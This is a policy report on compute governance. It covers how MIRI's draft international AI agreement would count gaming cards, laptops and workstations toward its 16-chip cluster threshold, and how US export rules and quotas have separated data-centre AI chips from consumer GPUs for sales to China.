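The number of workstation cards that make a covered cluster depends on which memory the rule counts. MIRI's new definition refers to "accelerator memory", but its explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, a type that Nvidia's RTX cards do not use. It takes 14 RTX PRO 6000s to make a covered cluster if the rule counts all memory on the card, or 32 if it counts only high-bandwidth memory.

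A gamer with one or two cards is far below the limit. Crossing it would take 38 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $76,000 at launch prices and draw nearly 22 kilowatts, not counting the computers that house them. That cost is still far less than the roughly $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give as the price of sixteen H100s.

### Whether a room of gaming cards would count

Thirty-eight RTX 5090 gaming cards in one room would count as a covered cluster under the draft as written. The draft describes AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but it lists GPUs among them and adds that the term may cover hardware built for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. According to the drafters' notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so the draft relies on total speed and would require monitoring for any set of chips that exceeds the limit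 and could train or run AI models.

The cards would only have to be in the same place to count, even if they weren't connected or doing AI work. A large gaming café, a film-effects studio or a shop with 38 of the cards in its stockroom could therefore have a covered cluster without training a model.

Read literally, the draft also covers many ordinary laptops, because it lists NPUs, the small AI processors they now contain. At the speed in the table, 793 such laptops in an office building would exceed the limit. Under the memory rule, 81 would be enough if the memory that a laptop's processors share counts as accelerator memory.

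The drafters clearly don't intend this. MIRI's summary says they chose the thresholds to exclude most household and personal use, and the notes to the agreement say nobody would cross the limit by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". The summary also puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That ratio is too high for the RTX 5090 and far too low for the laptop. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. A minimum speed for each chip would exclude the laptop, but one high enough to exclude the RTX 5090 would also let someone build a large unmonitored cluster from gaming cards.

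### Sales of single chips

The definition matters even more for people who own one or two cards, because some of the rules on sales have no minimum size.

Under the notes to Article V, which covers existing chips, governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that they notice if someone is collecting loose chips to build a cluster. Buyers would not have to register or accept inspection. A single H100 is exactly at the threshold, so a sale of two H100s or one GB200 would exceed it. A sale of one RTX 5090 would not, but a sale of three would if regulators count the cards together. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such chips but decided against it because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have registered the clusters.

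The articles themselves are stricter. Article V would require governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. Article VI, on chip production, would prohibit selling AI chips unless the technical body authorises and tracks the sale, although it would normally approve sales within the coalition. Neither rule has an exception for sales below one H100-equivalent.

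Article VI would also have monitors track every newly made AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If gaming cards count as AI chips, shops would have no obvious way to sell new ones to home users, who could keep their existing cards but might not be able to replace them. If gaming cards don't count, home users are unaffected, but the agreement wouldn't cover the room of 38 RTX 5090s. The current text uses the same definition of an AI chip for chip tracking and for the cluster threshold. The agreement could avoid the problem by treating gaming cards as AI chips only when they are part of a large cluster.

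The agreement also allows the Executive Council to cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence.

### Whether 16 is too low

One critic of the draft argued that the chip limit is much stricter than it needs to be. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, each rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at half that speed, would need about 1,980 years to match that. Since models trained at that scale had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought it would be enough to keep an unmonitored cluster from matching those runs for about fifty years. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, sixteen chips would need 198 years, and 64 chips would need about fifty.

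MIRI replied that the two sides were mostly measuring against different training runs. The critic wanted to keep people from reproducing the largest existing models, while MIRI wanted to keep them from passing 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less compute than those models used. MIRI also recommended calculating with 8-bit speeds, which would cut the critic's estimate of 1,980 years to about 1,000. At those speeds, 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so someone could secretly complete a prohibited run in about the time many legitimate projects take.

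The disagreement is therefore mainly about the training ban. If runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are safe, a ban at 10²⁴ is needlessly strict, and so is a chip limit designed to enforce it. MIRI agrees that current models are not yet dangerous in the way it fears, but like Yudkowsky and Soares, it argues for a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible response is to brake.

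Better algorithms also increase what a developer can achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit would match one that took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote the draft, which is more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. The critic's tenfold allowance would therefore last only about two years. A ban on research might slow this progress, but much of it could happen before the ban began.

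Another commenter thought that a superintelligence might need as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day. If so, a limit of 16 chips would be far too high, but governments could hardly inspect every machine capable of that much computation. The commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

MIRI's post on the thresholds says that clusters of 16 H100-equivalents "unfortunately probably" cannot be monitored reliably. According to the draft's notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. The notes say it is unclear whether this holds at 1,000 chips, and that the search is expected to become quite difficult below 100. Search methods would include sales records, power use and whistleblowers.

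If the limit were raised to 64, fewer owners would have to declare their chips, but hidden clusters would not be much easier to find, since 64 is still below 100. A limit of 1,000 might help with detection, but a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days, so MIRI would have to give up most of the protection the chip limit provides. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce, but they acknowledge that the technical body might later have to reduce it to eight, the number in the book.

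The drafters also suggest a timetable that starts with the clusters that are easiest to find. Governments would declare and consolidate all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide chips. The drafters compare the timetable to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

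### An earlier treaty with no chip threshold

An earlier draft treaty for a "global compute cap" also used 10²⁴ FLOP as its main limit, but started regulation at 10²¹ FLOP instead of 10²². It would cap the computation used to develop a model, not the number of chips anyone could own. Governments would report the size and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the draft gives no number for what counts as large.

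The earlier treaty doesn't set a number of chips, so small owners wouldn't have to count theirs, but it is stricter on people who use AI models. It would prohibit possessing or using any system above its limit. Someone who had downloaded DeepSeek-R1 would have to delete it, even if their machine was far too small to train anything similar. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep using it and even train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

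### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Neither government has proposed anything like the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest the two countries could approach it in stages. Each would first track the chips on its own territory. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most important AI systems and hardware, and warn each other of major training runs. Later, they would negotiate verifiable limits.

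The United States and China have taken a few of the early diplomatic steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The next meeting was due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents, although it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

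Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance at Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He did not list chip declarations or training limits among the subjects.

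Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue, or whether they discussed limits on chips that both countries would accept. Bessent mentioned chips afterwards only to say that the United States would restrict sales of advanced ones to China. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would normally approve such sales if it could track the chips.

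## How US export rules separate data-centre chips from gaming cards

The MIRI draft leaves its definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet. The United States has had a working definition since October 2022, because its export rules restrict sales of data-centre chips to China while allowing most gaming cards. Although the rules don't limit domestic purchases of either kind, they show how well a legal definition can separate the two and how chip companies respond to it.

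### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, lists sensitive goods under Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs. Advanced computing chips come under ECCN 3A090. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed chip to China and some other countries, and the bureau's usual policy has been to refuse licences for China.

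The classification uses two measurements, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.5.

The limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in force since 11 February 2025. The stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips. A note exempts chips from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800 and they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

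| Performance | Designed or marketed for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence, or an exception |
| TPP 1,600 to 4,800, density 5.92 or more | Licence | Not covered |
| TPP 2,400 to 4,800, density 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence, or an exception | Not covered |
| TPP 1,600 to 2,400, density 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence, or an exception | Not covered |
| Anything lower | Not covered | Not covered |

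For China, the exception is called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter tells the bureau about a planned sale and can go ahead without a licence unless the bureau objects.

The bureau changed the surrounding rules with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. That rule ended a worldwide licence requirement that the bureau had never enforced. It also removed two licence exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, doesn't list the performance limits among the changes and still refers to chips "designed or marketed for data centers".

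Without the marketing clause, the rule would cover many ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card that launched at $549 in 2025, has a TPP of about 1,980 and a density of about 7.5. Both figures meet the thresholds in the stricter paragraph, which also covers the H100. Modern gaming cards are dense because Nvidia makes them with recent manufacturing processes and includes many tensor cores.

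According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the bureau added the density limit in 2023 to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match the restricted ones.

### The RTX 4090

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and a chip-to-chip connection speed of 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090 gaming card, which went on sale the same month, exceeded the TPP limit but had no dedicated connection to other cards, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China.

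The two-part test also let through chips that the bureau wanted to stop. Nvidia made versions of its data-centre chips for China, the A800 and H800. It slowed their connections to other chips to 400 GB/s but kept their processing speed for AI the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau therefore dropped the connection test, which brought both the H800 and the RTX 4090 under the rule, as Mondaq describes. The same revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), introduced the exception for notified sales, which gives the bureau a way to allow exports of such cards.

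Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that is doubled by skipping zeros. Halving it and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 5,280, 10 per cent over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia could have tried to use the exception, but in December 2023 it released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent of the processing cores switched off. Its TPP of about 4,710 is under the limit, so as a gaming card it needs neither a licence nor a notification, even though its density is well above 5.92.

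The next generation's RTX 5090 is further over the limit, with a TPP of about 6,700, or 40 per cent too much. For the Chinese RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, Nvidia kept all the cores and all 32 GB of memory and restricted only the speed of AI calculations, which reduced the TPP to 4,750. Reviewers found that games ran almost as fast as on the full card. A manufacturer can therefore weaken a card for AI work without spoiling it for most buyers.

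In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would also need a licence to export chips that matched the H20 in memory bandwidth or connection speed. Press reports put the bandwidth limit at 1,400 GB/s, and the RTX 5090 D was above it at 1,792 GB/s. In August Nvidia replaced that card with a second version that had 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

Chinese gamers could buy a slightly weaker version of a top card throughout, and the rule did not require anyone to give up an RTX 4090 they already owned.

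### Designs that fit just under the limit

The two Chinese gaming cards belong to a longer series of products that Nvidia has designed around US limits.

| Limit | Nvidia product | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Connection of 600 GB/s (2022) | A800 and H800 | 400 GB/s |
| TPP of 4,800 (2023) | RTX 4090 D | about 4,710 |
| TPP of 4,800 (2023) | RTX 5090 D | 4,750 |
| TPP of 2,400 (2023) | H20 | 2,368 |
| Density of 3.2 (2023) | H20 | 2.9 |
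| Bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s (2025, as reported) | RTX 5090 D, second version | 1,344 GB/s |
| Bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s (2025, as reported) | RTX PRO 6000D | 1,398 GB/s |

The H20 shows that a company can improve the qualities a limit doesn't cover. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200; the gap in TPP is slightly larger. But Nvidia gave the H20 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which is more than the H100 has, and the H100's full connection speed. Bandwidth matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than would be expected from its TPP.

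The bureau anticipated some of this. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the limits but defeat the limits' purpose. Exporters would have to report these chips before selling them. Notification warns officials early and lets them tighten the rule, but it doesn't stop a company from designing the chip.

In January 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the applicant meets certain conditions. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have chosen which chips to allow and set the threshold just above them.

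A fixed speed limit also covers more consumer cards as they improve. The limit of 4,800 is just below the TPP of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, and gaming cards surpassed the A100's TPP little more than two years later. The RTX 5080, the second-best card of the current generation, has a TPP of about 3,600, 15 per cent more than the RTX 4080. Two more increases of that size would bring Nvidia's second-best card to about the limit. Officials could raise the limit regularly, but one high enough to exempt all gaming cards would also exempt data-centre chips like the A100, which buyers could then order in bulk.

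### Relying on the seller's description

The marketing clause avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on speed below 4,800, but it can treat cards with the same chip differently. Nvidia uses one chip in both the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a server card. The L40S has twice as much memory but slightly less bandwidth. An exporter can use the exception for the RTX 4090 but not for the L40S, because Nvidia sells the L40S for data centres.

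The seller's intent is also a poor guide to how the buyer will use a card. A workshop in China can ignore Nvidia's licence terms for its gaming drivers. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper by the American think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), cites news reports of workshops that add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them to fit servers. The conversion happens after export, so the card crosses the border as a gaming card.

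Even the performance test relies partly on the seller, because the Bureau of Industry and Security takes a chip's speed to be the highest figure the manufacturer has published. That is safe enough with Nvidia, which has good reason to advertise high speeds, but a little-known designer ordering chips from a factory in Taiwan might have reason to understate their speed.

In this situation, the bureau requires a factory that makes or packages an advanced chip to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The factory can drop this presumption if a designer the government trusts vouches for the chip's performance, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

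A transistor count is harder to disguise than marketing claims, and it separates phone chips from AI accelerators well. It does little to distinguish gaming cards from accelerators, since the RTX 4090's chip has about 76 billion transistors and the RTX 5090's about 92 billion, while the H100 has 80 billion. Nvidia's gaming business doesn't depend on the count, because Nvidia is on the government's list of approved designers. The November 2026 rule relies even more on who the designer is. Morrison Foerster reports that it gives factories fewer ways to set the presumption aside when a designer is in neither of the two trusted categories, "approved" and "authorized". Companies based in Israel and many other countries cannot count as authorized, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that the government has not already approved.

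The rules' complexity also burdens honest sellers. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that smaller firms without specialist lawyers would either break the rules unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it still simplified the text of 3A090.

### The IAPS study of consumer GPUs

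How much this matters depends on how useful gaming cards are for large AI projects. To assess their usefulness, IAPS simulated what would happen if Chinese organisations bought as many high-end cards as they could until 2035. It also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing, which spreads one job over many machines.

The simulations covered three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and keep their purchases small enough not to provoke tighter rules. In the second, they spend heavily and still have broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible because the US government would react, so it treats the scenario as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement restricts legal imports and some buyers turn to smuggling.

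IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. A million RTX 5090 Ds would provide roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The study found that gaming cards are awkward to use in a data centre because of their drivers, their physical shape and the lack of technical support, but IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would still train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, rising to five times in 2035. Gaming cards, however, offered three to six times as much theoretical speed for the money.

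Before OpenAI released GPT-5, IAPS calculated that the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, supply the computing power it expected GPT-5 to need. This would not have kept China level with the leading laboratories, and the stockpile would probably have had at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. The incentive to buy gaming cards therefore depends on the alternatives, which include Chinese chips, smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and, now, licensed H200s.

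The study's estimate of the speed gap may already be out of date. The GB200's rated training speed is twelve times that of the RTX 5090, well beyond the fivefold gap that IAPS forecast for 2035. Rated speed is only part of training performance, but the larger gap fits the study's view that Nvidia, which sells both products, earns more when serious AI customers have to buy the expensive one.

IAPS nevertheless advised the bureau to keep the marketing test for now and look for a technical definition that could eventually replace it. It argued that a precise technical line is very hard to write in a way that chip designers can't exploit, and it knew of no proposal that was good enough. The history of the H800 and the H20 supports that judgement. Designers can build a chip to fall just within a numerical limit, but a vague clause leaves officials room to decide that a product is really meant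 for data centres.

The bureau needs staff to exercise that discretion, and IAPS described it as understaffed. IAPS supported the bureau's request for $223 million for the 2025 fiscal year, up from $191 million. It also wanted the bureau to monitor where gaming cards go, refuse the exception to blacklisted buyers and to future cards that are highly suitable for large AI work, and require exporters to check their customers. IAPS suggested that manufacturers design gaming cards that differ more clearly from data-centre chips, which Nvidia partly did with the RTX 5090 D.

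### Workstations, desktop AI machines and unusual chips

Some products fit neither group. Nvidia also uses the RTX 5090's chip in the RTX PRO 6000, which has three times the memory (96 GB), and sells that card in workstation and server editions. The workstation edition, with a TPP of about 8,000, would need a licence or the exception. The server edition has the same chip and memory but could not use the exception because it is a data-centre product.

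Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer sold for AI development, poses the opposite problem. It has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, but a TPP of only about 2,000, so as a desktop product it falls outside 3A090. Under MIRI's proposed memory limit, eleven of these machines in one room, at a launch price of about $4,000 each, would form a covered cluster if the rule counts all their memory. Reaching the threshold by speed alone would take 127. The larger DGX Station is also a deskside computer, but it contains a Blackwell GPU of the kind Nvidia sells for server racks, with at least eight times the TPP limit. An exporter might argue that it is office equipment, and the phrase "designed or marketed" leaves unclear whether the test applies to the chip or the finished machine.

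Newer designs can also escape the memory test. The January 2026 rule limits "total DRAM bandwidth", which the law firm Pillsbury defines as the bandwidth between the chip and its dynamic random access memory, the separate memory chips that processors usually use. Groq, whose technology Nvidia has licensed, makes its design fast by putting the memory on the processor itself. Its newest chip can move 150 TB/s, nearly nineteen times the GB200's rate, yet its bandwidth under that definition is zero. The chip's TPP still counts, and a large model needs hundreds of these chips because each holds only a few hundred megabytes.

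TPP is also an imperfect measure. It is the speed a chip could reach in theory, and well-tuned training typically achieves 35 to 50 per cent of that, while poorly tuned work may achieve 10 to 20 per cent. A chip that spends less time waiting for data can do two or three times as much work as another with the same TPP. The start-up Taalas builds chips with one model wired permanently into the circuits. Such a chip can run that model very fast but cannot train another one, so its speed does not indicate the risk that a training limit is meant to control.

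### Which tests would work best together

A useful test measures a property that AI developers need and gamers don't. The table compares data-centre chips and gaming cards on the three properties US officials have used to separate them.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,840 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
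| L40S | Data centres | about 5,860 | 0.86 TB/s | 64 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | about 5,280 | 1.01 TB/s | 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | about 6,700 | 1.79 TB/s | 128 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | about 8,000 | 1.79 TB/s | 128 GB/s |

Processing speed alone is a poor way to separate data-centre chips from gaming cards, because the H20, a data-centre chip, is slower than both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Memory bandwidth separates them better, but games benefit from it too, and it rose by more than three-quarters between those two gaming cards. A threshold of 2.5 TB/s would work today, but gaming cards might exceed it within a generation or two.

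The speed of the links between chips separates data-centre chips from gaming cards most clearly. Training a large model depends on fast links. Games run on a single card, so Nvidia has no reason to give gaming cards fast links, and it removed the dedicated connector from them with the RTX 40 series. The bureau dropped its limit on link speed in 2023 because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both that limit and a limit on processing speed. Slowing the H800's links was therefore enough to exempt it, even at full processing speed. The H800 would have needed a licence if exceeding either limit had been enough.

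A stronger rule would therefore cover any chip that exceeds any one of three limits, for example a connection speed of 200 GB/s, a memory bandwidth of 2.5 TB/s or a TPP of 16,000. The first two would cover the H100, the H800 and the H20. The third would cover fast chips with unusual memory, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a data-centre chip announced in 2025 that uses the same type of memory as a gaming card. The rule would not cover the RTX 5090 or the RTX PRO 6000, and no one would have to judge how Nvidia markets them.

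Designers could still aim just below all three limits, but they would have to give up speed, bandwidth and connections together. The reported limits of April 2025 worked partly this way and led to the RTX PRO 6000D. According to press reports, large Chinese technology companies showed little interest in it.

The L40S would also fall outside these limits, and a technical test could do little to catch it while exempting the RTX 4090, because the two cards contain the same chip. A single card of either kind is of little concern to regulators, but ten thousand in one building would be a substantial AI cluster. The November 2026 rule already uses a total in one case. Morrison Foerster reports that its new control covers data centres that provide Chinese companies with a total TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. A limit on totals can cover cards that are individually too ordinary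 to control, but officials then have to know who has gathered them and where.

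## US rules that set quotas on exported AI chips

Two earlier rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits on total exports of AI chips. The first, published in January 2025, set a ceiling on American AI chips for most countries, but the government never enforced it. The second, published a year later, ties sales to China to sales in the United States. It is still in force, although Nvidia had stopped selling under it by November 2026.

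### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence to export data-centre chips to any country, but would have relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was based and how much computing power it wanted.

BIS sorted countries into three groups, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The first group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use in any of them without a licence or a limit. Another group was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS would normally refuse applications to export chips to them. All other countries faced quotas,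 including India, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 has a TPP of 15,840. The small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP therefore equals 1,698 H100s, and the country ceiling of 790 million equals 49,874. A company in Poland, one of the EU members outside the first group, would have faced more requirements as its purchases grew.

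| Computing power | In H100s | What would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Any small order | up to about 1,700 a year | No licence, but the buyer signs a certificate and the exporter sends it to BIS |
| 3.2 million TPP in one shipment | about 200 | The exporter also notifies BIS before shipping |
| Over 26.9 million TPP in a year | over about 1,700 | Licence, normally granted |
| 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | BIS refuses further licences |
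| 633 million TPP for one approved company, rising to 5.06 billion | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | Security standards, outside audits and a count of chips twice a year |

The small orders were small only compared with the largest data centres. At $25,000 each, 1,700 H100s cost about $42 million, and they are enough to build more than 100 of the clusters that the MIRI draft would allow without monitoring. Under that draft's assumptions about training speed, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which it bans training, in a week.

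BIS counted small orders by ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary. It did not count them towards the country ceiling, which covered only licensed chips. Thirty unrelated companies in Poland could therefore have imported a total of about 51,000 H100s a year without using any of the country's ceiling of 50,000. Washington could also have raised a country's ceiling by up to 100 per cent in return for its government's assurances about how the chips would be used and protected.

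A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", which BIS would approve in advance instead of licensing each purchase. Its data centres would have to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and an outside assessor would have to confirm this every year. The company could have no ties to the Chinese military, and it would have to give BIS a list of its customers and let officials review its records on site. In return, it would get its own allowance in each country, separate from the country ceiling. That allowance would rise every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of the year and 320,000 in 2027.

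BIS allowed a large cloud company based in the first group to place up to 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the group, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These percentages don't need updating as chips improve, whereas the fixed country ceiling, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, would have allowed just under 20,000 of the newer GB200s.

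Even for buyers in the first group, the exporter had to send BIS the buyer's certificate once a company's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. By coincidence, that threshold is almost exactly a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit of 253,440.

The quotas did not apply to gaming cards, because exporters did not need a licence to send most countries chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters sending the fastest cards to China and other embargoed countries would have had to notify BIS 25 days ahead and disclose whether the cards were going into a computing cluster and, if so, how large it would be.

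### Why the government withdrew it

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, complaining among other things that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. The fastest gaming cards did meet the rule's speed threshold, but Nvidia ignored the exception that would have let it sell them in most countries as before.

Friendly governments objected to being placed in the second tier, and the rule split the EU's single market by treating Germany and Poland differently. In May 2025, shortly before most of the requirements were due to take effect, BIS told its staff not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in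 the second tier.

Defenders of the rule worried about chips reaching China through other countries. The AI company Anthropic wanted to keep the rule but lower the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could place many orders just under it.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for American chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. This trade began before 2025, so withdrawing the rule without a replacement didn't create it, but the government left it largely alone for another eighteen months.

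### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The performance limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s apply to each chip, so the fastest chip allowed is equivalent to about 1.3 H100s. BIS reviews applications from exporters that meet the conditions case by case, and can still refuse the licence.

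The exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be at most half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. Each chip has its own quota, which rises with US sales. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.

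The two rules therefore used quotas for different purposes. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country that reached its ceiling would get no more licences, even if American customers were well supplied. The 2026 quota keeps China's purchases of one product below those of the United States, but sets no fixed limit on how many China can buy.

Several conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence.

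A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves the country. It checks the chips' speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed against the application, and may test only a sample that it selects. The laboratory must be American and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. Testing reduces reliance on manufacturers' published figures but does not show how the buyer uses the chips.

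The January 2026 rule changes only how BIS reviews applications for chips that already need a licence, so most gaming cards are unaffected. The rule does not mention consumer cards.

### What the quota allowed and what reached China

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures are from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent, Baidu and BYD received all the chips they sought, while Alibaba received 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

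Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the slower of the two, they would equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly 18 times the three-year cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland, which would not have counted small orders or sales to approved companies.

Far fewer chips reached China than the US allowed. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was promoting its own chips and required import licences. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent but required each company to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

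Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales. Chinese import policy seems to have held back deliveries more than the US quota did.

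On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, including those that BIS had already approved. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. US officials suspect that executive's former company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The January rule remains in force, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the existing chip restrictions were the right ones.

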